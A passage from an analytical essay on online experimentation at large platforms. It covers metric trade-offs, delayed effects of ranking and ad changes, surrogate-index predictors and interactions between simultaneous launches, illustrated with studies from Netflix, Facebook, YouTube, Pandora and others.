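### Evidence from past experiments

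Whether any of this happens on a real platform depends on how effects on different metrics correlate across proposed changes, which is easy to confuse with how the metrics correlate across users. People who click a lot also tend to watch a lot and keep their subscriptions, but a change that produces more clicks won't necessarily produce more watching or more subscribers. According to Provenzano's *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), Cunningham and Kim observed in a 2022 paper on experiments with several outcomes that desirable outcomes usually rise together across users, while changes to a product frequently trade one off against another.

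Clickbait is the standard example. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) point out that users who click more may also buy more, even though making items more like clickbait raises clicks and reduces purchases. They simulated this hypothetical case to show how it would distort an analysis, and had not found it at Netflix, where they worked.

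A company can look at its archive of past experiments and compare each change's estimated effects on A and B. But the shared users cause trouble here as well. Bibaut and colleagues show that

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

In the example with errors correlated at 0.5, the first term on the right is −0.0010 and the second is +0.00125. The sum is slightly positive, and the estimated effects have a correlation of +0.05, although the true correlation is −0.4. In a plot of all 2,400 tests, the two metrics would appear unrelated even though the platform was losing 5% of B a year.

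A similar distortion shows up in real data. Bibaut and colleagues plotted the estimated effects on a short-term metric against those on a long-term one for 96 comparisons from Netflix experiments. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million, because the smaller samples contained more of the shared error. Subtracting an estimate of that error reduced the typical bias by about 63%. An analyst using the smaller samples would have been too confident that raising the short-term metric also raised the long-term one.

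Some positive relationships remain after the correction. Chou compared effects on clicks with effects on plays, which matter more to the company, in 15 Netflix tests with a total of 50 changed versions, and found a strong positive relationship. To check for shared error, Chou split each experiment's users into two groups and estimated the effect on clicks in one and on plays in the other. The relationship hardly changed. A positive relationship is expected because people click on something before they play it, and the result is informative mainly about metrics as closely linked as these.

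Provenzano, who works at the fashion retailer Zalando, covers more metrics, testing how well 69 candidate proxies tracked short-term profit in 262 experiments on one consumer platform. The experiments typically had over two million customers per group. When the proxies and profit were measured on separate halves of the customers, all 69 proxies had a positive relationship with profit across experiments. Proxies more closely related to profit among customers also tended to have treatment effects more closely related to those on profit, the opposite of the clickbait pattern.

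This is evidence against the idea that trade-offs are everywhere, but weaker than a count of 69 candidates suggests. Fifty-five of them are combinations of the same 14 metrics. Profit was so noisy that only about a tenth of the variation in its measured effects appears to be real, and the uncertainty range for that share includes zero. A few experiments also carried much of the weight, so for the typical candidate the archive provided about as much information as ten equally informative experiments.

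A more general reason for caution about these results is that clicks, plays and the 69 candidates were all metrics that somebody considered as a stand-in for a company goal. People are unlikely to nominate a metric they think works against the goal, so archives of proxies should contain mostly positive correlations. These archives leave out the outcomes nobody nominated, which are the ones at risk from drift.

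### Engagement and quality

The reports on content quality mostly show the opposite. Many of the platform staff at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found negative correlations between quality scores and predicted engagement, and many said these were large and caused important problems in ranking. The negative correlations were stronger for reshares, especially in long chains, and for political and health content.

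Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as a post gets closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more on average, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. An internal analysis in 2019 found that Facebook's scoring system was more likely to class a post as low quality if it had high predicted engagement. Another internal analysis, in 2020, found that when Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, they rated posts with very high reach, particularly the top 1% or 2%, worse than average.

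These correlations are across posts, but the formula uses a correlation across changes. A launch that raises the weight on predicted comments moves posts with many predicted comments up the ranking, and if those posts are worse on average, quality falls. But many launches work differently. A better prediction model might find posts that are both more engaging and better, and fixing a bug that showed people the same post twice could raise time spent without lowering quality. So a negative correlation across posts makes a negative correlation across changes more likely for some kinds of launch, but it doesn't establish one for a whole year's mix of launches.

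Correlations across posts are also hard to measure. Suppose a platform shows a post only if the sum of its predicted engagement and quality scores is high enough. A shown post with low predicted engagement must then have a high quality score. The two scores can therefore be negatively correlated among shown posts even if they are uncorrelated in the full pool of candidates. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this, though the participants felt that they often had enough evidence of a true negative relationship.

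Two studies that seem to contradict the general pattern found that a platform's full ranking can beat a chronological feed on quality. In a 2020 experiment, users given a chronological feed saw 70% more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook, and 20% more on Instagram, than users with the normal ranking. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. In both studies, the normal ranking used quality signals as well as predicted engagement. The results don't show whether the next launch chosen for engagement will raise or lower quality.

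The closest evidence about actual changes comes from platforms that altered their quality terms. Facebook removed several of them for a random group of users, and a month later those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. Both effects later reversed, but a launch review takes place in the first weeks, so a team judged on views or watch time would have had reason to make Facebook's change and avoid YouTube's.

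A negative correlation is therefore plausible for launches that change how much weight the ranking gives to engagement and quality. The share of launches that do this is unknown, and an overall correlation as strong as −0.4 would surprise many people who run these systems. This section uses −0.4 to show how the arithmetic works.

### If the correlation is positive or weak

A defender of the usual process can reply that changes that improve one metric mostly improve others too. If effects on two metrics have a high positive correlation, the company would launch nearly the same changes whichever metric it used. In the example in Cunningham's essay, with a correlation of +0.9, launching on A raises B by 11.7%, compared with 13.0% if the company had launched on B directly. The premise that the metrics capture what matters would then be false, but relying on it would do little harm.

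In a 2022 Facebook analysis, using predicted dislikes in ranking raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. If a platform launched changes based on such survey answers, the same effect might well improve its feed in ways nobody had planned.

The choice of launch rule seems to matter in practice. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) reexamined 123 Netflix tests and estimated that a new launch rule would have produced 33% more of the company's main outcome. Netflix adopted the rule. This result doesn't measure the correlation between metrics, because rules can differ in how much evidence they require as well as in which metric they use. But it suggests that sensible rules can pick different changes.

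Even a weak correlation can move B noticeably. The expected shift is proportional to ρ, so a correlation of −0.1 still lowers B by 1.3% over 200 launches, about twice the random part. At −0.05, the expected and random parts are roughly equal. Few people would mention a correlation of −0.1 in a report on past experiments, but a platform that runs ten times as many tests would lose 13% of B to it.

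A correlation measured in one year may also be out of date by the next, because it depends on what engineers propose. If a company sets up a team to increase comments, the mix of proposed changes will shift, and so will their side effects on other metrics. The correlation may also tend to fall as a system matures. Fixing the faults in a crude ranking system can improve every metric at once. Once engineers have fixed most of them, more of the remaining ways to raise A will lower B. Economists would say that the system is approaching its Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which one metric can rise only if another falls. This argument is theoretical, and there is little published data to test it.

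### How a company could find out

A company with a large archive can estimate the correlation with the split that Chou and Provenzano both used. For each past experiment, including those whose changes failed, an analyst divides the users at random into two halves and estimates the effect on A from one half and on B from the other. The halves contain different people, so the chance errors are independent, and the covariance across experiments reflects only the true effects. Comparing the estimates for A between the two halves gives the true spread of the effects on A, and the same method works for B. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two spreads gives ρ.

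Including the failures is important because nearly all the estimates on A for launched changes lie in a narrow range above the threshold, which makes any relationship with B harder to see among those changes alone.

In the running example, splitting the users in half raises each standard error to 0.071%. The correlation between A in one half and B in the other is then about −0.13, because noise weakens the true correlation of −0.4. With 100 tests, the standard error of that correlation is 0.10, so the company would learn very little. With 2,400 tests, it is 0.02, and −0.13 is more than six standard errors from zero. The company could then clearly detect the problem from past tests, even though no single test showed it.

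For a survey that one user in a hundred answers, the analyst could compare the answers with A measured on everyone else. Even so, the analyst would need about 4,900 tests for a true correlation of −0.4 to reach 1.96 standard errors, and roughly 16 times as many for −0.1. The largest platforms run enough experiments for that, if they ask the same question in all of them and keep the answers. No large social media company appears to have published such an estimate for content quality or for what users say about their feeds.

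## Effects that appear after the test has ended

Most tests in a company's archive lasted a week or two, so even a good estimate of how changes affect a second metric would describe only their early effects. The argument that approved steps produce an approved system also depends on the assumption that a short test shows the lasting effect at full scale. Platforms have little choice but to rely on this assumption. All the experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, which typical tests are too short to measure, so companies extrapolate from short tests.

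### Why effects change over time

Some effects fade because they depend on novelty or confusion. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a test on the msn.com homepage in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the difference shrank rapidly from day to day, apparently because people who wanted their webmail learned that the button no longer led there. Microsoft stopped the test midway. A fading effect can still be worth having. Pinterest's experiment with badges ran for more than a year and raised daily users by 7% at first, an effect that later fell to 2.5%, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

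Other effects grow as users learn. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, expanded its search history to include shortcuts to recently used mini-programs (small apps inside WeChat). *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a seven-week test of this change with 1.3 million users. The effect on searching rose sharply for two weeks, then levelled off slightly below its peak.

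Trust and habit tend to work more slowly. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's results less relevant for some users, they put more effort into refining their searches, which a careless analyst could mistake for engagement. They gradually lost confidence and came back less often. On social media, Sigerson and colleagues report, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along an exponential curve, then

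effect after t days = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

On the last day of a two-week test, 28% of the final effect is visible, and the average effect over the two weeks is only 15% of the final one. A change that eventually reduces the platform's daily users by 0.3% therefore reduces them by an average of about 0.04% during the test. To detect that smaller drop, the platform would need about 47 times as many users as it would if the full effect appeared at once. Short tests also overrepresent heavy users, since someone who opens the app once a month may never enter the test.

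Running the test for longer doesn't show how creators will react to a launch. Suppose a change doubles the reach of provocative posts among the users who have it. In a test on 1% of users, a provocative creator's total reach rises by about 1%, which they will hardly notice. After the launch it doubles, and creators have a strong reason to write more such posts. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, make the same point about advertisers and publishers, whose reactions a test on randomly chosen users can't capture. The long experiments with chronological feeds that Cunningham and colleagues collected also measured only effects on viewers. Prediction models adapt too, since they may learn mostly from behaviour under the old ranking during a small test, but learn from behaviour under the new one after a launch.

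### Three reversals

Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a group of users it called its "minimal integrity holdout". A month later, the group saw about 0.4% more posts. Removing the terms that lowered clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years the group was less active than other users.

The delayed effect of those terms may not explain the whole reversal. If Facebook added or improved other quality terms during the two years and withheld those from the group too, the later result also includes their effects.

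YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos followed the opposite pattern. Watch time fell by 0.5% at first, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group of users without the change. The early loss was ten times the standard error in the earlier example with 5.6 million users per group, so a team that reviewed the change at three weeks would have had clear evidence against it.

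Facebook also ran a year-long test in which some users got only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Their usage fell at first. The company's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), had suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more, and kept the test going. Usage slowly recovered, and after a year it was higher than among people who got the normal number of notifications.

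Numbers are available only for the early effects in these three cases, so it is hard to say whether the later effects were large enough to outweigh them. The YouTube and notification results also come from the companies themselves, which had good reason to publicize results showing that patience was worthwhile.

### Ads at Google and Pandora

Researchers have measured slow effects more carefully for ads than for ranking. An extra ad brings in revenue immediately, while any loss of attention or audience comes later, so companies have a financial reason to measure that loss.

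People who see poor ads can learn to ignore ads in general, which Hohnhold and colleagues call ads blindness. To measure it at Google, they had to separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing different ads. They did so by comparing people who currently saw the same ads but had seen different ones before:

- At the end of a test, they gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in how readily people clicked on ads came from their earlier experience.
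- To follow the learning as it happened, they also gave the new version to a fresh random sample each day, drawn from browsers that normally got the old one. For that day, this sample got the same version as the long-term test group, without the months of experience.

These studies usually lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say had a positive effect on the business. Short tests could have supported showing more ads, because they measure the extra revenue before users learn to ignore them.

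*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much longer experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine groups, each with about 1.8 million listeners, got different numbers of ads, and a control group of 18 million got the usual number. The group with the most ads heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the fewest. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

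These differences grew for about a year and stabilized after 12 to 15 months. Early in the experiment, 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, and by the end it reduced listening by 0.07%. Pandora introduced the extra ads over six weeks, but that can't explain growth over a year. Only 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all.

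The waiting time also depends on the metric. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users. The effect on listening also took more than a year to stabilize, but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

Long exposure to ads doesn't always have a measurable effect. Facebook kept a random group of users free of ads in their feeds for years, and researchers estimated how much users valued Facebook through an experiment in which people gave it up. The *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports no significant difference in that value between users with and without ads. This is evidence against the idea that a small annoyance repeated for years must turn people against a product. It doesn't contradict the Pandora result, because people can value a service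 equally and still use it for different amounts of time.

### How often effects change sign

Most workshop participants did not regard reversals as a common problem. They thought the public literature exaggerates them because a reversal makes a more interesting story. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and could not find one. Google found that the early effect usually has the right sign even when its size is wrong.

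The participants named exceptions, saying reversals are more common when a change involves content quality or relevance, when a game's monetization is too aggressive, and in some pricing experiments where customers book in advance. The exception for quality is important here because many ranking changes affect quality, intentionally or not. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large, and companies reserve long tests for their most important changes, so the long tests that exist don't represent ordinary launches well.

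The best systematic evidence comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared launch decisions based on 14 days of data with decisions based on the measured effect over 63 days. Across 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, with 1,098 test versions, the decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

Much of that agreement comes from versions that neither method would launch. For every 100 versions that qualified on the 63-day result, the 14-day prediction picked 65 of them and about 17 others that didn't qualify. None of its picks had a significantly negative 63-day effect. Combined with the 95% figure, this implies that only about one version in ten qualified on the 63-day result, so a rule that launched nothing would have agreed with that result about 90% of the time.

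The 63-day result is also an average that includes the first 14 days. If a change raised viewing by 0.4% for 35 days and lowered it by 0.4% for the next 28, the average would still be slightly positive. The Netflix tests are good evidence that running a test for two months instead of two weeks seldom prevents a harmful launch. They provide little evidence about effects that take a year to appear, as at Pandora, or two years, as in Facebook's integrity holdout.

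### Whether small errors add up

In the earlier example, 200 launches raised the launch metric by 13%, or 0.065% each. The lasting total depends on whether those gains grow, shrink or hold steady after the tests end.

| What happens after the tests | Lasting change in the launch metric |
|---|---|
| All gains last | +13.0% |
| All gains fade by half | +6.5% |
| 10 launches turn into losses of the same size | +11.7% |
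| 10 launches turn into losses of 0.5% each | +7.4% |
| Each launch has a delayed effect of 0.05%, up or down at random | +13.0%, give or take 0.7% |
| Each launch has a delayed loss of 0.05% | +3.0% |

When gains fade, the company overestimates its progress, but the system doesn't become worse than it was at the start. Rare reversals make it worse only if they are very large. If one launch in 20 reverses, each reversed launch has to lose about 19 times as much as an ordinary launch gains before the total gain falls to zero.

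Delayed losses in the same direction are more serious, and they can occur despite the finding that reversals are rare. In the last row of the table, about a third of the launches eventually lower the metric. But if the company ran a second, long test of each launch, with new users and the same standard error of 0.05%, only about 4% would show a significant loss. An analyst could honestly report that reversals are rare even though the platform had lost three quarters of its gains.

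Whether delayed errors share a direction depends on what the launches do. The errors from a better video model and a faster loading screen probably don't. But a company that decides on early results will tend to accept changes that raise activity now and do harm later, and to reject changes that lower activity now and help later. It would approve removing Facebook's clickbait terms and reject YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. Both decisions would leave more low-quality posts or videos in the ranking, so the two mistakes would not offset each other.

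Suppose Pandora had raised the number of ads by 64% in 50 launches of 1% each. Based on the reported figures, each launch would have reduced listening time by 0.02% after a month and 0.07% after 21 months. Neither a month-long nor a 21-month test of a single launch would have detected the loss, because the standard error was over 0.2% even with 1.8 million listeners per group. The short-run losses would add up to 1%, but the long-run loss would be about 3.5%. With a moving baseline, the losses from early launches would develop in both groups of every later test and cancel out of the comparison.

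This calculation assumes that listeners react to the total number of ads, however gradually it rises. Goli and colleagues found that listening fell in a nearly straight line as ads increased, with no sign that the first few extra ads were harmless. That supports the assumption, but they did not test whether listeners tolerate a slow increase better than a sudden one.

A delayed loss can also occur in a metric that didn't move in the test. Evidence that significant effects rarely change sign offers little reassurance about such a loss, because there was no early effect to reverse. It also offers little reassurance about losses caused by creators, which a test on a small share of viewers wouldn't reveal however long it ran.

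### Predicting long-run effects

Companies can try to close the gap by predicting the long-run effect from short-term data. The standard method, called a surrogate index, works as follows:

1. An analyst takes past users and fits a model that predicts a later outcome, such as visits after six months, from behaviour in the first two weeks.
2. The company runs a new test for two weeks and uses the model to predict the later outcome for every user in it.
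3. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimate of the long-run effect.

If the model is a weighted sum of early metrics, this is the same as

predicted long-run effect = b₁ × effect on metric 1 + b₂ × effect on metric 2 + …

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for days active and 0.1 for posts read. A change that raises days active by 0.2% and posts read by 1% then has a predicted long-run effect of 0.22%.

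The method assumes that the early metrics capture every route by which the change affects the later outcome, and that the relationship between early and later behaviour is the same in the new test as in the old data. Both assumptions are doubtful when the old data come from ordinary use. People with a lot of free time are active now and will be active in six months, but making someone else more active this week doesn't give them more free time. At Pandora, Goli and colleagues found that methods based on ordinary usage data suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, whereas the experiment showed that more ads increased them.

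Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, tested the assumptions on 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company. Trends in average outcomes were a poor guide to how the effects of changes developed over time. Their alternative treats each past experiment as one data point, finds those whose early effects most resemble the new experiment's, and uses them to estimate how effects develop between day 20 and day 55. This avoids the problem with ordinary usage data, but it requires many long experiments, which few platforms have.

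A further difficulty is that a launched ranking change never ends, while standard surrogate methods suit treatments that stop and leave an after-effect, such as a job training programme. Huang and colleagues instead predict users' behaviour period by period, with the change still in place, and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. In two WeChat experiments, this reduced bias by about 60% on average compared with two simpler forms of extrapolation.

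However, participants at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe often found that the early effect on the metric they cared about, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor, led to decisions as good as those from an elaborate model. They also distrusted predictions that nobody could explain.

### When teams optimize the predictor

A predictor can work well on past experiments and fail once teams start trying to raise it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In one workshop participant's example, a platform finds that engagement on day 7 is linked to engagement on day 60, and a team then sends users a notification every seven days to raise day 7 engagement.

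Suppose that in past tests, a 1% rise in the share of users active on day 7 went with a 0.6% rise on day 60, because the tested changes had made the app more useful. A new notification raises activity on day 7 by 3%, so the predicted gain on day 60 is 1.8%. The true gain may be zero, or negative if people respond by turning notifications off. The estimate was accurate for the earlier changes, but the notification raises early activity without making the app more useful.

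If engineers try many ideas and launch those with the highest predictions, they will tend to favour ideas whose predictions are too high, even if nobody deliberately games the predictor. Adding more users to each test won't fix this, because the error is in how the predictor relates early behaviour to later behaviour. The resulting errors are mostly in the same direction, so they add up over hundreds of launches.

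The risk is greater when a predictor becomes a company's standard. Netflix adopted a launch rule that uses a metric researchers built from past experiments, and it had computed that metric for 257 tests by the time Chou and colleagues wrote. Their reanalysis of earlier tests is good evidence that the metric would have improved past decisions, but it can't show how engineers' proposals will change now that they know what scores well on it.

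How quickly a predictor fails probably depends on what it measures. Google's model used ad quality to predict how users would react to ads, and the easiest way to raise such a prediction is to show better ads. Activity on day 7 is easier to raise without improving anything. Even so, Hohnhold and colleagues found that their models worked much less well for changes to page design than for changes to the ads. Sigerson and colleagues similarly warn that a predictor learned from notification tests can mislead when applied to ranking, and can go out of date even for notifications. A company can check its predictor by keeping a few launches with favourable forecasts under test for a year and comparing the forecasts with the results.

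## When launches change each other's effects

A predictor can go out of date because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the system, which other launches keep altering. A higher reply weight has a different effect in a feed of friends' posts than in a feed of strangers' arguments. Two changes that each passed a fair test may therefore work badly together. How much this weakens the argument that individually approved changes produce an approved system depends largely on whether the platform tested them one after the other or at the same time.

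### Two helpful changes that do harm together

Suppose an engineer proposes raising the reply weight from 3 to 6, as before, while another team builds a candidate source that finds strangers' posts with lively comment threads. The table gives invented figures for average minutes spent per day under each combination.

| | Old candidate sources | New source added |
|---|---|---|
| Reply weight 3 | 30.00 | 30.14 |
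| Reply weight 6 | 30.12 | 29.95 |

Either change alone increases time spent, by 0.12 minutes for the reply weight and 0.14 for the new source. A few lively threads make the feed more interesting, but with the higher reply weight they fill the top of it, and people close the app sooner. With both changes, time spent falls by 0.05 minutes. An interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects:

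interaction = −0.05 − (0.12 + 0.14) = −0.31 minutes

Published examples tend to involve page design, where the problem is easy to see. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments*, a post by the online marketplace's staff, imagines one team turning the navigation bar orange to make it stand out and another doing the same to the shopping cart icon, which makes the cart hard to find. Interactions in ranking are harder to foresee. Etsy's search results, ads and recommendations compete for the same shoppers' attention, so improving one can take visits from the others. Interactions can also be positive. For example, a better model for predicting replies can make a higher reply weight more useful.

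Whether two changes interact depends partly on whether their effects are assumed to add or multiply. In an example from *Interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023), one change raises the share of visitors who buy something by 5% and another raises it by 10%. The post multiplies the effects to get an expected joint gain of 15.5%. Someone who added them would expect 15% and count the extra half a point as an interaction. The choice hardly matters for two small changes.

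### Why interactions are hard to detect

To measure an interaction, an analyst needs all four groups in the table. If N users are in both tests and each test gives its change to half of them, each of the four groups has N/4 users. With σ for the standard deviation of the metric:

standard error of one change's effect = √(2 × σ² / (N/2)) = 2σ / √N

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ² / (N/4)) = 4σ / √N

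The interaction's standard error is twice that of a simple effect. With a million users and a standard deviation of 25 minutes, it is 0.10 minutes instead of 0.05. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple effect therefore takes four times as many users. If the interaction is half as large as the effect, detecting it as clearly takes 16 times as many.

Running tests in layers makes this harder, because few people are in both tests of any pair. On a platform with 20 million users, a test with 5% of them has a million users and gives the change to half. For any two such tests, only 12,500 people get both changes. Even if the analyst counts everyone outside a test as having the old version, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.23 minutes. The interaction in the example is more than twice as large as the gain from the reply weight, but it would be less than 1.4 standard errors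 from zero.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. A thousand changes form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). If none of them interacted, about 25,000 pairs would show a significant interaction at the usual 5% threshold. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the analyst would have to ignore estimated interactions smaller than about 5.3 standard errors. With a million users in both tests, that cutoff is 0.53 minutes, over four times the gain from the reply weight. The thousand changes also form about 166 million triples, and three changes can interact in ways that can't be detected by testing pairs.

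Companies therefore tend to look for interactions selectively. *Detecting interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) describes how Vista, a printing company, can test for an interaction with a regression that includes a term for users who get both changes. This needs data on every user, so when there are many combinations to check, the post suggests a test that takes less computation but is less sensitive. LinkedIn's tool for analysing tests jointly runs only on request, because computing every combination would be infeasible (Hosseini, *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, 2026).

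### What strict sequence guarantees

Fortunately, a platform doesn't have to detect interactions to take them into account. Write M(S) for the value of a metric under system S. If the platform tests its changes strictly one after another, each on top of the last, the true effects add up to the total change:

M(S₅₀₀) − M(S₀) = [M(S₁) − M(S₀)] + [M(S₂) − M(S₁)] + … + [M(S₅₀₀) − M(S₄₉₉)]

Every term except M(S₅₀₀) and M(S₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Each bracket is the true effect of one launch on a system that already contains all the earlier ones, so it includes the interactions with them. If launch 50 reduces the gain from launch 3, that loss is part of launch 50's effect.

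In the example, the reply weight launches first and adds 0.12 minutes. The platform then tests the new source on top of it, finds a true effect of 29.95 − 30.12 = −0.17 minutes, and rejects it. If the new source had launched first, it would have added 0.14 minutes and the reply weight would have subtracted 0.19. The combined effect is −0.05 minutes in either order, but the order determines which team gets the bad result, which complicates dividing the credit between them.

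This limits how much interactions can weaken the argument for approved steps. If every launch truly raised time spent when the platform tested it on top of the earlier ones, the final system produces more time spent than the original, however strongly the changes interact. The estimates could still be too high, but not because of interactions.

A series of improvements can still miss a better system. *Interaction effects* (2022) describes a website owner who tests a picture of a red truck against a blue truck and finds that customers prefer the blue one. The owner then tests the blue truck against a blue car, and customers prefer the truck. They might have liked a red car best, but the owner never tested it. Ranking engineers can miss a better system in the same way if two changes help only when they launch together.

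The total is also an average, so it can be positive even when some users are worse off. Hosseini constructs a case with two changes, here called P and Q, that each affect 30% of users. P adds 3 points for each user it reaches and Q adds 4, but an interaction of −10 leaves the 9% who get both 3 points worse off than with neither. Both changes pass when tested in sequence, because Q still helps the 21% of users who get only Q. Hosseini calls launching both the worst option, with an average gain of 2.35 against 4.00 for launching only Q, but these averages cover different sets of users. Per 100 users, launching only Q adds 30 × 4 = 120 points, and launching both adds 21 × 3 + 21 × 4 − 9 × 3 = 120. Launching both is therefore no worse overall than launching only Q, and clearly better than launching neither, as the sequential tests indicated.

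### Where the guarantee fails

Large platforms don't test their changes strictly one after another. Suppose the two teams in the example run their tests at the same time, each on 5% of users. Only 2.5% of the people in the reply test have the new source, so the test measures

0.975 × 0.12 + 0.025 × (−0.19) = +0.112 minutes

By the same calculation, the new source's measured effect is +0.132. With a million users in each test, both results would typically be significant. The platform launches both changes, and time spent falls by 0.05 minutes.

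If each test instead covered all users and gave its change to half of them, the measured effect would be −0.035 for the reply weight and −0.015 for the new source. These do add up to the true total of −0.05, but the platform would probably reject both changes, even though either one alone would have been an improvement.

The damage depends on how many launches overlap in this way. If 200 launches are spread evenly over a year and each follows a two-week test, each test overlaps with about 15 others, which makes roughly 1,500 overlapping pairs out of 19,900. To cancel the 13% gain in the earlier example, the interactions in those pairs would have to average about −0.0085%, a loss equal to 13% of the average launch's gain, and the tests would have to miss them completely. On a platform that launches ten times as fast, each test would overlap with ten times as many others, so an average interaction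 a tenth as large would be enough to cancel the gain.

The sum of the test results also leaves out any change in a launch's effect after its test ends. Suppose an early launch brings in new creators, whose posts gradually make the platform more attractive, and a later launch reduces the reach of small accounts. If the new creators take three months to give up, a two-week test of the later launch won't show that it undoes the earlier one's benefit.

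A change can also affect people who don't have it. Advertisers have limited budgets, so an ad system that attracts more spending in the test group may take some of it from the control group. If two equal groups each bring in $50 of a fixed $100 budget, and the new system shifts the split to $60 and $40, it appears to raise revenue by 50%. After the launch, the total is still $100. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a series of ad tests at LinkedIn. The measured difference between the groups shrank as the company gave the new version to more members, because the total ad budget hardly grew.

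The sum is exact for both quality and time spent, but reviewers can use it to stop a bad launch only if they measure the metric that the launch harms. If they ignore an outcome, interactions between all 19,900 pairs of launches can accumulate unnoticed. In the earlier example, launches selected for time spent lowered quality by 0.026% each, or 5.2% over the year, assuming no interactions. If the launches also interacted, and the average pair's interaction lowered quality by a hundredth as much as a single launch did, the year's loss would roughly double.

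### How common interactions are

Companies that have looked for interactions between simultaneous tests have found few. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* examined four major products, each running hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. For one day on each product, it compared every pair of tests on every metric, making hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Three of the products showed no interactions beyond what chance would produce. In the fourth, about one comparison in 50,000 did, and none of these involved a change that significantly helped one group and significantly harmed the other. The company had not separated tests it expected to clash, so the result isn't just due to good planning.

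Kohavi and colleagues, who also worked at Microsoft, had earlier reported much the same. Vaquero, Twomey and colleagues (2021) summarize that work in *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation*, writing that companies that checked all pairs of tests overnight found that interactions were relatively rare and were more often software bugs than real effects.

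These studies are good evidence against large interactions. They are weaker evidence against small ones, as Microsoft acknowledges. With so many comparisons, a single interaction has to be about five standard errors from zero to stand out. The overall distribution of results is more informative, and it was close to what chance alone would produce. If every pair had an interaction half as large as its standard error, about 8% of comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, which would be easy to see. But if every interaction were a tenth of a standard error, the share would be 5.1%, which would be very hard to distinguish from the 5% expected by chance.

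Small changes are unlikely to have large interactions. *Interaction effects* quotes Gelman and Hill, who write that inputs with large effects of their own also tend to have large interactions. But many small interactions can add up to a large one. Suppose the teams in the example had each split their change into ten steps. If the effects vary smoothly, each step has a tenth of the original effect, and two steps from different teams have a hundredth of the original interaction, or −0.0031 minutes. Each of these interactions is far too small to detect, but there are 100 such pairs, so the total is still −0.31 minutes.

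The studies also cover all kinds of tests, from ads to page layout. According to Spotify's *metric interaction effects*, detectable interactions are rare when experiments modify different parts of the product, such as different screens or algorithms. Many ranking changes alter the same feed and contribute to the same score, so studies of all kinds of tests may understate how often ranking changes interact.

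The most direct test on recommendations comes from a Chinese video platform with more than 350 million daily users. In *Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues analysed major changes to the algorithms behind its Discover, Live and For You pages. The platform tested all eight combinations of these changes for three weeks in early 2021, and the analysis used about 258,000 users for each combination. The separate effects on time spent were +0.76% for Discover, −0.27% for Live and +1.09% for For You, though the researchers rescaled these percentages to conceal the real figures.

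| Pages with the new algorithm | Sum of separate effects | Measured effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover and Live | 0.49 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
| Discover and For You | 1.85 | 2.30 | +0.45 |
| Live and For You | 0.82 | 1.39 | +0.56 |
| All three | 1.58 | 2.12 | +0.54 |

Ye and colleagues treat the data as evidence that effects don't simply add up. For the two-page combinations with significant effects, adding the separate effects gave estimates that were off by 30% on average. But the significance levels in Renyu Zhang's slides on the study, *Deep Learning Meets Double Machine Learning*, imply a standard error of about 0.37 for each measured effect. The standard error is then about 0.52 for the pair differences and about 0.74 for the three-page difference. Only one difference is more than one standard error from zero, and only slightly. All four are positive, but they rely on the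 same control group, so chance error in that group could have pushed them all the same way.

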